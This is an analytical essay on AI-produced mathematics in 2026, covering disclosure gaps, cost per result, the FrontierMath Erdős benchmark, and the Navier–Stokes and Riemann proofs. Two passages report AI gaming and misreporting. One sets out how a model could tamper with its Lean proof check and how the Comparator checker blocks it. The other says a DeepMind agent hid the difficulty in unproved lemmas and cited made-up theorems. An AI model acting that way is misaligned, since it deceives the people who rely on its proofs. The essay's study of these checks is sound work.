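The last figure is 48 times the first, even though the lab tried only ten times as many problems as it solved. A failure costs more than a success because the lab stops once it has a proof but spends the full budget on a problem it can't solve. An outsider who knew the number of problems but not the stopping rule would guess $2,000 per result, which is still far too low.

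In Science Media Centre Spain's *OpenAI announces the results of ten mathematical research problems*, Senén Barro, a computer scientist at the University of Santiago de Compostela, compared the announcement to a lottery winner's story. A winner who turned €20 into €20,000 has done much less well if he also spent €5,000 on losing tickets. Barro added that a proof keeps its value whatever it cost to find. But a mathematician deciding whether to pay for an attempt on her own problem needs the figure in the last row of the table.

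### Reruns on an older model

OpenAI presented the results as Astra's but didn't publish a comparison with earlier models. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, gave the same ten problems to Fable, a model his company had already released to the public. Fable solved five within 24 hours. He said it worked autonomously from a generic prompt, without internet access, and that he took care to keep information about OpenAI's proofs from reaching the model.

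Alpöge works for a competitor, but comparing Fable's five out of ten with Astra's ten favours Astra. OpenAI picked the ten problems because Astra had solved them, so Astra was bound to score ten. If Astra had a 60% chance of solving each one on a fresh attempt, it would solve six on average in a rerun. The selection also left out any problem that Fable could solve and Astra couldn't. The real gap may therefore have been smaller than five problems in ten.

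Yuen's experience is some evidence on the other side. About a month before the announcement, he tried GPT-5.5 on his problem, which concerns repeated games between players who share quantum states, and it made little progress. Such failures rarely become public, and Yuen mentioned this one only because Astra had since succeeded. A fair comparison would give each model the same budget on a list of problems fixed in advance, as Epoch AI later did with 68 open Erdős problems.

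### Earlier work that the announcement left out

OpenAI said in its original announcement that the ten problems had "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade". Several mathematicians objected within days, Howlett reported on 6 August in *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*.

The ball-packing proof depends on an argument that Steven Miller of Yeshiva University and a collaborator published in 2016. According to Howlett, OpenAI's paper presented the argument as its own. Miller called the omission systematic and said it pointed to research misconduct.

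The complaint about non-sofic groups was milder. Astra's key step combined ideas from two papers that Andreas Thom of the Dresden University of Technology published with co-authors in 2016 and 2019. Thom called the new proof "creative and at the same time elementary". Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, thought OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to credit these ideas in the paper. He objected instead to the company's publicity, because the two earlier papers showed that people had not been stuck.

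Most readers would take "no progress" to mean that Astra had no recent work to build on, when in fact it did. OpenAI could defend the sentence on a narrow reading, because the earlier papers supplied ingredients but perhaps none of them advanced the *main* result. By Yuen's account, Astra's proof for his problem also built on earlier work, beginning where his own 2016 paper left off.

Miller's charge of misconduct is harder to assess. A language model can reproduce an argument without citing its source, and Lean can't detect this because it checks only whether each step follows, so someone has to search the literature separately. In its announcement, OpenAI took responsibility for the correctness of the manuscripts and proofs, and argued that presenting an AI's proof as a person's work would be dishonest. It took less care to avoid presenting people's ideas as the AI's.

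The theorems stand, but this affects what they show about Astra. Combining published ideas for the first time is valuable, but it is a smaller advance than inventing them. Someone forecasting what the next model will do needs to know what existing work this one started from.

OpenAI responded by changing the text. By 5 August The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter, was quoting a version in which each result "resolves or makes substantial progress on a long-standing open problem". The new wording dropped the claim about the decade and made clear that some of the ten results, such as the new limit on ball-packing, were partial. Howlett linked to an archived copy of the original page. ClinicalTrials.gov stores every old version of an entry so that readers can check the earlier wording, whereas a company can overwrite a web page.

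### The release of 6 October 2026

Two months later OpenAI published 722 papers that a newer internal model had produced on 372 problems. This time it disclosed that it had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). The company said it had drawn on recommendations from an independent advisory group of mathematicians, but it rejected the group's request to stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders can't use.

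The resulting success rate of 9% counts all 372 problems, but Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI claimed full solutions for 63% of them (about 234) and solutions of special cases for another 27%. Counting only the full solutions lowers the success rate to 6%. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42% of the 372 problems (about 156). By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics.

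OpenAI also published an estimate that the average result used compute equivalent to "roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking". Leech and colleagues convert this very roughly into 1 to 20 million tokens, or $100 to $1,000.

The average leaves out the problems that the model failed to solve. If each failure also took three hours, OpenAI used about 12,000 hours, or 32 hours for each of the 372 problems with a result. By Leech and colleagues' conversion, that would be between $1,100 and $11,000 per result. The true figure would be higher if failures took longer than three hours on average, and lower if they took less.

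OpenAI said that a single agent had produced most of the results from a single prompt (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). This is a clear statement about human assistance, and much better than anything in the August announcement. If it is accurate, nobody fed the model partial proofs in those cases, as Ryu had done with ChatGPT. But it doesn't rule out repeated attempts, because a lab could also say this of a proof found by one of 20 separate agents given the same prompt.

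The result that attracted the most attention concerns the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that all the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function have real part 1/2. The function's behaviour determines how evenly the prime numbers are spread. OpenAI's model proved that none of these zeros has a real part above 7/8. Previously, nobody had been able to exclude even a strip of fixed width from the region where they could lie. The company said that this proof did not come from its standard procedure, which Leech and colleagues take to mean that it used far more than three hours of compute. The published averages are therefore least informative about the most important theorem in the release.

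| | August 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems with results | 10 | 372 |
| Problems tried | Not given | About 4,000 |
| Cost of finding solutions | About $2,000 in total | About three hours of ChatGPT Pro each, on average |
| Cost of unsolved problems | Not given | Not included in the average |
| Prompts | Not given | For ten proofs |
| Human role in finding proofs | Arguments attributed to the model, guidance not described | One prompt to one agent for most results |
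| Account of the reasoning | Model-written, for all ten | Summaries for ten proofs |
| Lean proofs | All ten | 42% of problems |

Disclosure clearly improved where the August announcement had been weakest. Outsiders could calculate a success rate, which they couldn't do from that announcement, and could examine some of the prompts. OpenAI also put the papers in a public repository with a revision history, so readers could see which proofs it had withdrawn.

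In other respects, OpenAI disclosed a smaller share of its work than before. In August it had published an account of the reasoning behind every result, but in October it did so for fewer than 3% of the problems. Many papers also lacked a Lean proof, and some were very hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), the mathematician Melissa Lee recalls a senior colleague saying that, as a journal editor, he would have put one of the papers straight in the bin. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal Lean statements matched the original problems. They were less worried about the zeta-function result, whose formal statement is only nine lines long and uses a standard definition.

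### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The full hypothesis was proved six weeks later, and this time a person announced it. On 20 November, Alpöge wrote on his own website that he had found a proof "working with Claude". Binder says that Alpöge used internal Claude models.

Alpöge released a short statement and about 17 million lines of Lean, but no conventional paper. TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) reports that the AI's attempt at an ordinary-language version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and that Alpöge called it an unreadable "travesty of 'slop'". Within a day the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative, which maintain Lean and its main library of mathematics, had checked the code and declared full confidence in the proof.

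Alpöge's account of the human role was more informative than a label such as "autonomous". According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he described steering the work from an easier mathematical setting to one where he hoped to combine two ideas, and said that a crucial late suggestion came from Claude. The work would probably rate a C on the scale that Feng and colleagues proposed, meaning that people and AI both made essential contributions. Forecasters can infer from his account that Claude could help an expert prove the hypothesis, but not whether it could have done so from a single prompt.

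Anthropic had also published an earlier failure on the same problem. In August, it reported that it had asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab at the Riemann hypothesis" and that the attempt had failed. During the attempt, Claude had raised the proven minimum share of zeros that obey the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%. Anthropic named the original target instead of presenting the new bound as the goal, which is what CONSORT asks of researchers who change an outcome.

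That post gives outsiders one dated failure to compare with the success in November. It doesn't give a full count of Anthropic's attempts, but for OpenAI's ten results, readers had only Brown's remark that attempts at some other problems had failed.

Costs remain the hardest item to compare between companies. When Binder tried to estimate them on 2 December, he found that the labs released usable data inconsistently. His average cost per solved problem is based on nine cases, and the amount of computation used varied among them by a factor of 50.

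## FrontierMath Erdős: a fixed list of problems with every attempt counted

Outsiders who can run a model themselves don't have to wait for the lab to publish its failures. On 1 September 2026 Epoch AI released FrontierMath Erdős, a benchmark of 68 open conjectures, with five models' results on all of them. Adamczewski and Bloom designed it to close most of the gaps they had found in the labs' announcements. Erdős's problems had by then become "a central proving ground" for the largest technology companies and "a series of PR coups", in Quanta Magazine's words.

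### The list and the rules

Bloom chose the conjectures from 652 problems that his website listed as open. He looked for the most difficult and interesting ones, and required that a human solution to any of them would merit a paper in a high-level journal. He estimated that AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of this standard.

Every conjecture is a statement in Lean. Epoch took 50 of the statements from Formal Conjectures, a library maintained by Google DeepMind. AI wrote the other 18, and Bloom reviewed them. Firsching, Lezeau and colleagues (2026) describe Formal Conjectures as containing 2,615 formal statements, 1,029 of them open research conjectures.

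A model can succeed by proving a conjecture or by disproving it. Some other benchmarks of open problems ask for a particular object, such as a graph with certain properties, which may not exist. Epoch estimates that 10–40% of the problems in one of its earlier benchmarks are unsolvable for this reason, so a failure there may not reflect the model's ability. In the new benchmark, a problem is unsolvable only if Lean's axioms are too weak to prove or disprove the conjecture.

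Each model gets one attempt per conjecture. The attempt ends when the model produces a verified proof, spends $300 or has worked for 72 hours. All models use the same scaffold, which Epoch has published. It lets them run code, delegate work to helper agents, keep notes and see how much of the budget is left. They get no hints or internet access, but can search an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier.

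Epoch announced the list and the first results on the same day, so for the first five models, readers have to trust that Epoch had fixed the conjectures and limits before it saw any results. This doubt doesn't apply to later models, because the list is now public.

### How the checker blocks cheating

A Lean file can run other code while Lean is processing it, so a submission could include code that tries to tamper with the check. Epoch uses Comparator, a program that Lean's developers built to withstand this. The model works in one sealed environment, and only the text of its proof passes to a second one with a clean copy of Lean, so any changes the model made to its own copy of Lean or of the conjecture don't carry over. Comparator also processes the proof inside another sandbox and computes the verdict outside it, where code hidden in the proof can't affect the result.

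Comparator then checks that the submitted theorem and every definition it depends on are identical to Epoch's. Otherwise a model could prove a similar but easier statement, or redefine a term so that the conjecture became trivial. Lean also lets users write "sorry" in place of a missing step, or assume the desired result as an axiom. Comparator rejects both, because it permits only Lean's three standard axioms. Finally, it checks the whole proof with Lean's kernel, the core program that verifies each inference, without relying on any check the model ran.

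What Comparator can't judge is whether Epoch's Lean statement means what Erdős meant. Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, describe how a DeepMind agent settled two Erdős problems as written in Lean, which led the team to discover that the word "density" needed a more specific meaning in each. (The agent then solved the corrected versions too.)

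### Two resolutions, and a third that didn't count

A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 conjectures (3%). Two older OpenAI models (GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) and two Anthropic models (Claude Fable 5 and 5.1) resolved none.

Astra disproved problem 74 in 15 hours for $218. Erdős and two colleagues had asked whether a graph, a network of points and links, could need infinitely many colours to give linked points different colours, even if every finite piece was very close to needing only two. They suspected it could, but Astra showed that it can't if the pieces are close enough. Astra also proved problem 126, on how few primes can divide the sums of pairs from a set of numbers, in 16 hours for $247.

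OpenAI hadn't published Astra's prices, so Epoch's software used Sol's. Astra's prices turned out to be about twice as high, so attempts stopped at a nominal $300 had actually cost between $545 and $572. With the extra money, Astra disproved a third conjecture, problem 1, for $405.

Adamczewski and Bloom recalculated the cost of every attempt from its token counts and left problem 1 out of the score. They reasoned that an attempt that failed with the larger budget would also have failed with $300, so no other result changed. They admit that the correction is imperfect, because Astra's budget display still showed about $140 remaining when it had spent $300, and it might have worked differently with an accurate display. They thought correcting the results was better than discarding the run.

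FrontierMath Erdős excludes the result on problem 1, though it must have been tempting to keep. Counting it would have raised the score from 3% to 4%, and the problem, which dates from 1931, was probably the oldest of Erdős's still open. He called it "perhaps my first serious problem". The footnote explaining the error gives the original rule, the mistake and the cost of the excluded result, so a reader who thinks $405 is close enough can count it. The COMPare team accepted changes of outcome on the same principle, provided they were disclosed. The Study 329 article didn't disclose its switch, so readers couldn't undo it.

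### What a resolution cost

Epoch made further attempts with the same version of Astra, using larger budgets and varying the scaffold. It reported these separately because they didn't follow the benchmark's rules. Across all attempts, including the main run, Astra resolved five conjectures.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
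| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

All of this took over $220,000 of compute, compared with roughly $20,000 for the main run. The second figure appears to assume that every failed attempt cost $300. At Astra's actual prices, 65 failures at $545 to $572 each, plus the three successes, come to about $37,000. The cost per resolution therefore depends heavily on what one counts:

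| What the calculation includes | Compute | Resolutions | Cost per resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cheapest success on each solved problem | $1,586 | 5 | $317 |
| The main run with the $300 limit | About $20,000 | 2 | About $10,000 |
| The main run as it actually happened | About $37,000 | 3 | About $12,000 |
| All attempts | Over $220,000 | 5 | Over $44,000 |

A lab could truthfully announce that its model had settled five important conjectures for an average of $317 each. OpenAI's August estimate of about $200 per result may have been this kind of figure. Epoch's total spending per resolution was about 140 times as high.

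The $10,000 figure is useful to someone who wants to give Astra one $300 attempt at each problem on a similar list, but it is very uncertain because it rests on two successes. If the 68 conjectures were a random sample from a larger pool, the result would be reasonably consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 0.4% to 10%, and the expected cost per resolution could be anywhere from $3,000 to more than $80,000. The figure also depends on the spending limit. If Epoch had stopped each attempt at $200, Astra would have resolved none of the conjectures, and there would have been no cost per resolution to report.

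The $44,000 figure is what Epoch spent on exploring the list. It includes five more attempts at problem 74 after the first had succeeded, and repeated attempts at problems that Astra never solved. Somebody who only wanted solutions would have skipped the extra attempts at problem 74, but couldn't have known which problems Astra would fail to solve. Both averages are a poor guide to the cost of solving a particular conjecture, since Astra once solved problem 74 for $47 but didn't solve 63 others with any amount that Epoch tried.

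### What repeated attempts reveal

All ten successes on problems 74 and 126 cost less than $300. Astra would probably solve both again if Epoch reran the benchmark under the same rules, so its 3% score was not a lucky run on these 68 conjectures. The main uncertainty is how it would do on a different list.

Problem 548 is the Erdős–Sós conjecture of 1962, which predicts how many links a graph needs before it must contain every tree of a given size (a tree is a connected graph with no closed loops). Bloom calls Astra's proof "surprisingly short and elegant", but Astra found it in only one of three attempts. A lab that tried once would most likely have recorded a failure. If a lab tried three times and announced only the proof, readers wouldn't know about the two failed attempts.

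Even "1 of 3" probably overstates Astra's success rate on a problem, because the table lists only problems that Astra solved at least once. If Astra had a 5% chance per attempt on each of 20 conjectures, three attempts at each would solve about three conjectures on average, and nearly all of those would be listed as "1 of 3". Readers can avoid this mistake because Adamczewski and Bloom also report the 172 unsuccessful attempts at 56 other conjectures.

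Repeated attempts also showed that Astra could solve the same problem in different ways. Its four proofs for problem 126 contain three distinct arguments of different strengths, which show that the number of primes must grow at least in proportion to the eighth root, the cube root or the square root of the size of the set. For a set of a million numbers, these bounds are about six, 100 and 1,000 primes, ignoring constant factors. All three arguments answer Erdős's question, so the Lean check gives the same result for each.

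Solving two problems when the older models solved none would normally be weak evidence that Astra is better. But Astra solved both on every attempt, so luck is unlikely to explain its successes. The older models' failures could more easily be bad luck, because Epoch reported only one attempt per problem by each model. A model with a 50% chance of solving each problem would miss both a quarter of the time.

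Epoch's account of the extra attempts leaves out those cut short by technical failures and doesn't give the budget or scaffold used in each unsuccessful attempt. An outsider can therefore see that spending more led to more solutions, but can't work out how quickly the success rate rises with the budget.

### Limits of the benchmark

A model can have the right idea and still score nothing, because it must also write the proof in Lean. According to Epoch AI, the first AI proof about the unit distance conjecture filled 18 pages, but the later Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines. The written proof could cite a deep theorem, but Lean's library didn't contain that theorem, so the Lean version had to prove it from scratch. A model with a $300 budget would be very unlikely to manage that. Astra's 3% is therefore best read as a minimum for what it could have proved in ordinary mathematical prose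 on the same budget.

Bloom describes his selection as "a very personal and subjective judgement". Seven of the problems concern Sidon sets (sets of numbers in which no two pairs have the same sum), so one new insight might solve several of them. Three others of the 68 conjectures give different answers (five, six or seven) to the same question, how many colours are needed for a certain colouring of the plane. Proving one would disprove the other two, so a single discovery could add three resolutions, which is more than Astra's whole score. A biased list distorts the success rate more than it distorts a comparison between models, but it could distort the comparison too if one model is especially good at the topics Bloom likes.

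Epoch's commercial ties to OpenAI go beyond the funding of the original FrontierMath. Epoch AI's *Open Problems* discloses that OpenAI is so far the only customer for the programs that check answers to a separate benchmark of unsolved problems. The new benchmark leaves little room for favouritism in the marking, since the conjectures and scaffold are public and Comparator determines which answers count. But Adamczewski and Bloom should have said who paid for the over $220,000 of compute.

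By 29 October, 17 of the 68 conjectures had solutions, according to the web page for Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark. Many came from OpenAI's release earlier that month. Solving a quarter of the list in about two months is remarkably fast for problems of this standard. This share isn't comparable with Astra's 3%, because the 17 include solutions found by different people and models under different budgets. The page marks whether each solution came from an official run, another attempt by Epoch, or someone else.

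Those published solutions will eventually enter the training data of new models. To correct for this, Epoch removes any conjecture that was solved before a model's training data ends and compares all models on the rest. Once Epoch removes all 17, Astra's existing score on the remaining 51 will be zero, because it solved none of them. A newer model could then look better than Astra by solving just one of the 51. To compare later models fairly, Epoch will need new open problems that none of them has tried.

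### Two larger counts from DeepMind

Two Google DeepMind teams had already published the number of Erdős problems they tried. Tsoukalas and colleagues ran an agent on all 353 Erdős statements then available in Formal Conjectures, and stopped each search after 3,000 rounds of work if it had not found a proof. The agent resolved nine statements (2.5%), which belonged to seven numbered problems. Adamczewski and Bloom consider only four of the seven unambiguously resolved, because some statements were parts or variants of a problem. Tsoukalas's team also tried 492 conjectures from an encyclopedia of number sequences and proved 44 (9%).

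The paper puts the cost at a few hundred dollars per problem but says this does "not capture the full cost of discovery", because finding the tractable problems meant running the agent on all 353. If every search had cost $300, the total would have been about $106,000, or nearly $12,000 for each statement resolved. The failed searches may well have cost more than $300 each, because they ran until the limit.

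Tsoukalas and colleagues also looked at a random sample of the failures. The agent often moved the whole difficulty into an unproved lemma that restated the original problem in slightly different words, even after the team had told it not to. In other cases it relied on theorems it had made up and presented as established. A failure count alone wouldn't have revealed either problem, and knowing about both helps when checking a proof that isn't in Lean.

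The team later tested a much simpler agent on the nine statements, and it solved all of them, though at higher cost on the hardest. This is good evidence that the elaborate scaffold wasn't essential for these nine. The team didn't run the simpler agent on the other 344, so the result doesn't show that the two agents are equally capable overall.

The other study is the December 2025 sweep of 700 problems with Aletheia, and its count of new results depended heavily on checking. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) report in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* that they once believed they had nine new solutions, but had five by the time they published in January. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) gives a final count of four. The reductions before publication came from searching the literature and reading the problems more closely, which took the team longer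 than checking the mathematics.

The team reported that 137 of the 200 solutions it could judge were fundamentally flawed. It emphasised such figures on Tao's advice and argued that claims about AI speeding up science tend to leave out the hours people spend checking bad output. But mathematicians saw only the 212 answers that Aletheia's own checker had passed. The other 488 may include some correct proofs, so 13 meaningful solutions out of 700 is the success rate of the system and its filter combined.

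| | Aletheia sweep | Tsoukalas and colleagues | FrontierMath Erdős |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the system tried | 700 problems | 353 formal statements | 68 conjectures |
| How they were chosen | Everything Bloom's site listed as open | Everything already in the library | Bloom's choice of the hardest and most interesting |
| New resolutions | 4, including partial ones | 9 statements | 2 |
| Share of the list | 0.6% | 2.5% | 3% |

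The lists and units differ too much for the percentages to show steady progress over the nine months. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) similarly notes that different projects using AI on Erdős problems "expose different units of evidence". Astra's 3% is probably the most impressive of the three, since Bloom had left out the easy problems that accounted for most of Aletheia's successes.

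## The Navier-Stokes proof: a detailed account that left disputes open

On 8 September 2026, a week after Epoch AI released FrontierMath Erdős, OpenAI announced that about 10,000 agents running on an unreleased model had solved the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gave the order of events, much of the human steering and the number of tokens used, including those used on problems the company didn't solve. This was far more than OpenAI had disclosed in August. People still disagreed about whether it had solved the right version of the problem and whether it had benefited from other mathematicians' unpublished work.

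### Four official versions of the problem

For a fluid of constant density, the main equation is, in suitable units,

∂*u*/∂*t* + (*u* · ∇)*u* + ∇*p* = Δ*u* + *f*.

Here *u* is the fluid's velocity at each point and *p* is its pressure. The term Δ*u* represents viscosity, the internal friction that smooths out motion, and *f* is any outside force, such as gravity. Mathematicians want to know whether a flow that starts smoothly can "blow up", meaning its speed grows without limit in a finite time.

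The Clay Mathematics Institute set out four statements in 2000 and offers the prize for a proof of any one of them. Under statements A and B, every smooth flow stays smooth forever if no outside force acts on it. A concerns a fluid that fills all of space, and B a flow that repeats at regular intervals in space. Under statements C and D, which cover the same two settings, some smooth starting flow and some smooth force lead to a breakdown of smoothness. A mathematician can prove C or D with a single example and may design the force.

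A and C could both be true if flows can blow up under a suitable force but never without one. So a proof of C meets the official terms without settling whether a fluid can blow up without an external force.

### From the rumour to the proof

OpenAI started training the model on 28 August and was still training it during the effort. On Tuesday 1 September, its researchers heard rumours that somebody had resolved two Millennium problems. They decided to try the model on all six still open, along with "a few other high-impact problems" and a set of easier ones. The agents worked in groups and could exchange messages within them, run code and read a stored copy of the internet. Some groups received statements A and B, and others received C and D.

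One of the easier problems concerned the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity. Nearly 100 agents worked on it for about 50 hours and proved that an Euler flow can blow up even without an outside force. OpenAI's researchers then decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target. They moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems and added the Euler proof to the agents' prompts.

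The researchers also encouraged the groups to try different approaches. They later used Codex, the company's coding agent, to gather the most useful insights from each group and share them with the others. When a further-trained version of the model became available, they switched the agents to it. The successful group had the proof on Saturday 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to translate it into Lean and check it.

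OpenAI says people supplied no mathematical ideas, because the follow-up prompts drew on the agents' own results. But people decided which problem deserved more agents, which earlier result to build on and when to pool ideas. It is therefore unclear, as with OpenAI's First Proof solutions, whether the proof would rate an A or a C on Feng and colleagues' proposed scale. Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem*, published before OpenAI had responded to the magazine, described researchers finishing the job "with a single prompt", but OpenAI's chronology shows that this was wrong.

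The chronology can't show which change mattered most. If work on the Euler problem began no earlier than the rest, the agents solved it with at most 38 of the 88 hours left. In that time OpenAI added agents and supplied the Euler proof, and may also have pooled the groups' insights and replaced the model. Someone who repeated the effort with the original model, or without the Euler proof, might have failed.

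### What 300 billion tokens would cost

OpenAI reported that the agents wrote about 130 billion tokens while resolving Navier–Stokes and about 300 billion across all the problems they attempted. The second figure is a rare total that includes unsuccessful work. In August, OpenAI had estimated only the cost of finding the solutions it announced.

The model had no public price, but OpenAI charges $50 per million output tokens for Astra. Amazon, which also sells access to OpenAI's model, charges $75 when the model handles very long texts.

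| | Output tokens | At $50 per million | At $75 per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes | 130 billion | $6.5 million | $9.8 million |
| All other problems | 170 billion | $8.5 million | $12.8 million |
| Total | 300 billion | $15 million | $22.5 million |

Willison's (2026) blog post *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, named after OpenAI's page, also estimates the total at $15 million. These estimates use customers' prices for a different model, not OpenAI's costs. The company's own figures are vaguer. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics team, estimated the cost of computation at "several million dollars". Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* reports that executives put the cost of solving the problem in the "millions of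 dollars".

The $6.5 million figure is consistent with both statements but doesn't confirm them. OpenAI presumably pays less to run Astra than it charges customers, while the newer model may be more expensive to run. The token counts also leave out everything the agents read. If they read ten tokens for every one they wrote, Astra's input price of $10 per million would add $13 million to the Navier–Stokes figure. Providers charge about a tenth as much for text already in the system's temporary memory, so if most of the text was stored there, the addition would be closer to $1.3 million.

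Even the lowest estimate is more than 30,000 times the $200 per result that OpenAI gave in August. The Euler proof was probably much cheaper. It took about 5,000 agent-hours (100 agents for 50 hours), while the Navier-Stokes proof would have taken 380,000 to 880,000 (10,000 agents for 38 to 88 hours). If agents wrote at the same rate on both problems, the Euler proof would have cost roughly $37,000 to $86,000 at Astra's price. This estimate is very rough, but a university department could afford that far more easily than $6.5 million. OpenAI could have removed the guesswork by publishing a token count for each problem.

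OpenAI also left out how many problems it tried and what happened on most of them. In September it announced no solution to any of the other five Millennium problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge proved with Claude 11 weeks later. But OpenAI had taken agents off those five problems partway through, so its lack of success is weak evidence of what the model could have done with the full effort.

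### Whether the outside force was a loophole

OpenAI proved C and D, the two statements that allow a force. According to Scientific American, most experts usually leave the force out because they had assumed it didn't affect whether a flow could blow up. The magazine expected some of them to say that OpenAI had solved the problem only through a loophole.

The Navier-Stokes result wasn't a case of outcome switching. *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026) answers the charge that the proof relied on a loophole by noting that the official formulation included a smooth force, so nobody invented this version after the agents had failed at a harder one. OpenAI could have announced a success on any of four targets, but that doesn't make a checked proof less reliable.

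OpenAI's wording was less careful than its mathematics. In the opening paragraph of its page, OpenAI says that the equations "can develop a singularity in finite time", without mentioning a force. It mentions the force further down, where it also specifies that it proved C and D. Readers who saw only the opening could easily have concluded that a fluid can blow up without an outside force. This is a mild case of spin, and adding the words "under a smooth outside force" would have prevented it.

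Later work weakened the objection that the proof relied too heavily on the force. In *A Simplified Proof of Finite-time Blowup of Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing*, Lei and Ren (2026) gave their own complete version of OpenAI's proof and showed that the force can be arbitrarily small. In their construction, the force fades extremely quickly near the place and time of the blowup. They start just before the blowup, with the fluid already moving, and magnify the region around it, where hardly any force remains even after magnification. Lei and Ren, both mathematicians at Fudan University, did this without OpenAI's logs, which suggests that outsiders can check and build on a published proof even when they know little about how a lab found it.

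On 20 November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, proved blowup without even a tiny force. Tao (2026) describes their strategy in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. With heavy use of AI, they built an approximate solution numerically, then used rigorous theory to show that an exact solution lies nearby. Their result covers both all of space and the periodic setting, so A and B are false. The agents that OpenAI had assigned to prove A and B in September therefore could not have succeeded, however capable they were.

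This proof also had a disclosure gap. Faisal (2026), in *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof*, reported the next day that the 600,000 lines of Lean assumed that a particular numerical solution exists, which Alpöge and Buckmaster had not yet released. They had published only its hash, a short code computed from the solution file. Readers can use the hash to confirm later that the file is unaltered, but they need the file itself to check the calculation.

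The prize won't settle the argument over the force soon. Under the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems*, a solution must appear in a qualifying publication, at least two years must pass after that, and mathematicians must generally accept the solution. OpenAI has said it doesn't intend to claim the prize.

### The dispute with Buckmaster and Alpöge

Just before midnight on 7 September, about 12 hours before OpenAI's announcement, Buckmaster released results that he and Alpöge had obtained after almost a year of work with Claude and Codex. They had extended a method developed by the Madrid mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, which builds a singular flow by adding ever finer layers to a smooth one. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had already produced blowups this way, but for the Euler equations they had needed an irregular force. On 15 August,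 Alpöge and Buckmaster found a way to use a smooth force instead, and Lean had verified the proof by 22 August.

The researchers had not solved the Navier–Stokes problem, though they told people they had an unverified proof for an easier version. Tao (2026) wrote in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium* that he thought their approach had "a high likelihood" of extending to the full equations. He also wrote that outside events had led them to release their papers before the papers were ready. According to Quanta Magazine, word of their progress had leaked to OpenAI.

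The two sides agree on much of the priority question. OpenAI credits Alpöge and Buckmaster with the forced Euler result and claims the forced Navier–Stokes result for itself. Charles Fefferman of Princeton, who wrote the official description of the prize problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story.

Buckmaster and OpenAI disagree over how the company came to a forced solution. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI turned to forcing after learning of his work with Alpöge, according to Scientific American. He said the company eventually agreed that it had sent its first prompt after receiving information about that work. OpenAI accepts that a rumour prompted its effort, but says the rumour was only that two Millennium problems had been solved. It says it realised later whom the rumour concerned, and that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the work before its release.

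The mathematics partly supports each side. OpenAI's agents settled the Euler problem without a force, which Alpöge and Buckmaster had not done at the time, and Bubeck said they had used totally different means. But Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reported that the agents' Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to the one the two mathematicians had been using. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the approaches appeared different. Even a close resemblance wouldn't prove a leak, because Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had published their method and the agents could read a stored copy of the internet.

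The rumour could have helped OpenAI even if it contained no mathematics. Willison compares this to computer security, where hearing that a program has an undisclosed flaw can be enough for someone to set agents searching for it. Likewise, a lab that believes a famous problem has just been solved has more reason to spend millions of dollars on it. OpenAI deserves credit for disclosing the rumour, since readers would otherwise have assumed it had picked the problem unprompted.

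It is unclear whether OpenAI trained a model on the unpublished drafts that Alpöge and Buckmaster had put into Codex. Bubeck said, "We did not use their prompt or proofs to prompt our models," but this does not address training. OpenAI says no one accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It also says it "cannot rule out" that de-identified data from the two men's use of its products helped improve its models, though it considers this unlikely. Buckmaster has said he doesn't know whether this happened.

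The answer depends partly on the type of account they used and partly on dates. According to Axios, OpenAI doesn't train on what enterprise customers type by default, while people with personal accounts have to opt out. OpenAI gives Astra's knowledge cutoff, roughly the date of the latest information in its training data, as 30 April 2026, more than three months before the August breakthrough. OpenAI's account of the proof doesn't include the new model's cutoff. If it was similar and OpenAI added no user data later, the breakthrough can't have been in the new model's training data, though earlier drafts might have been.

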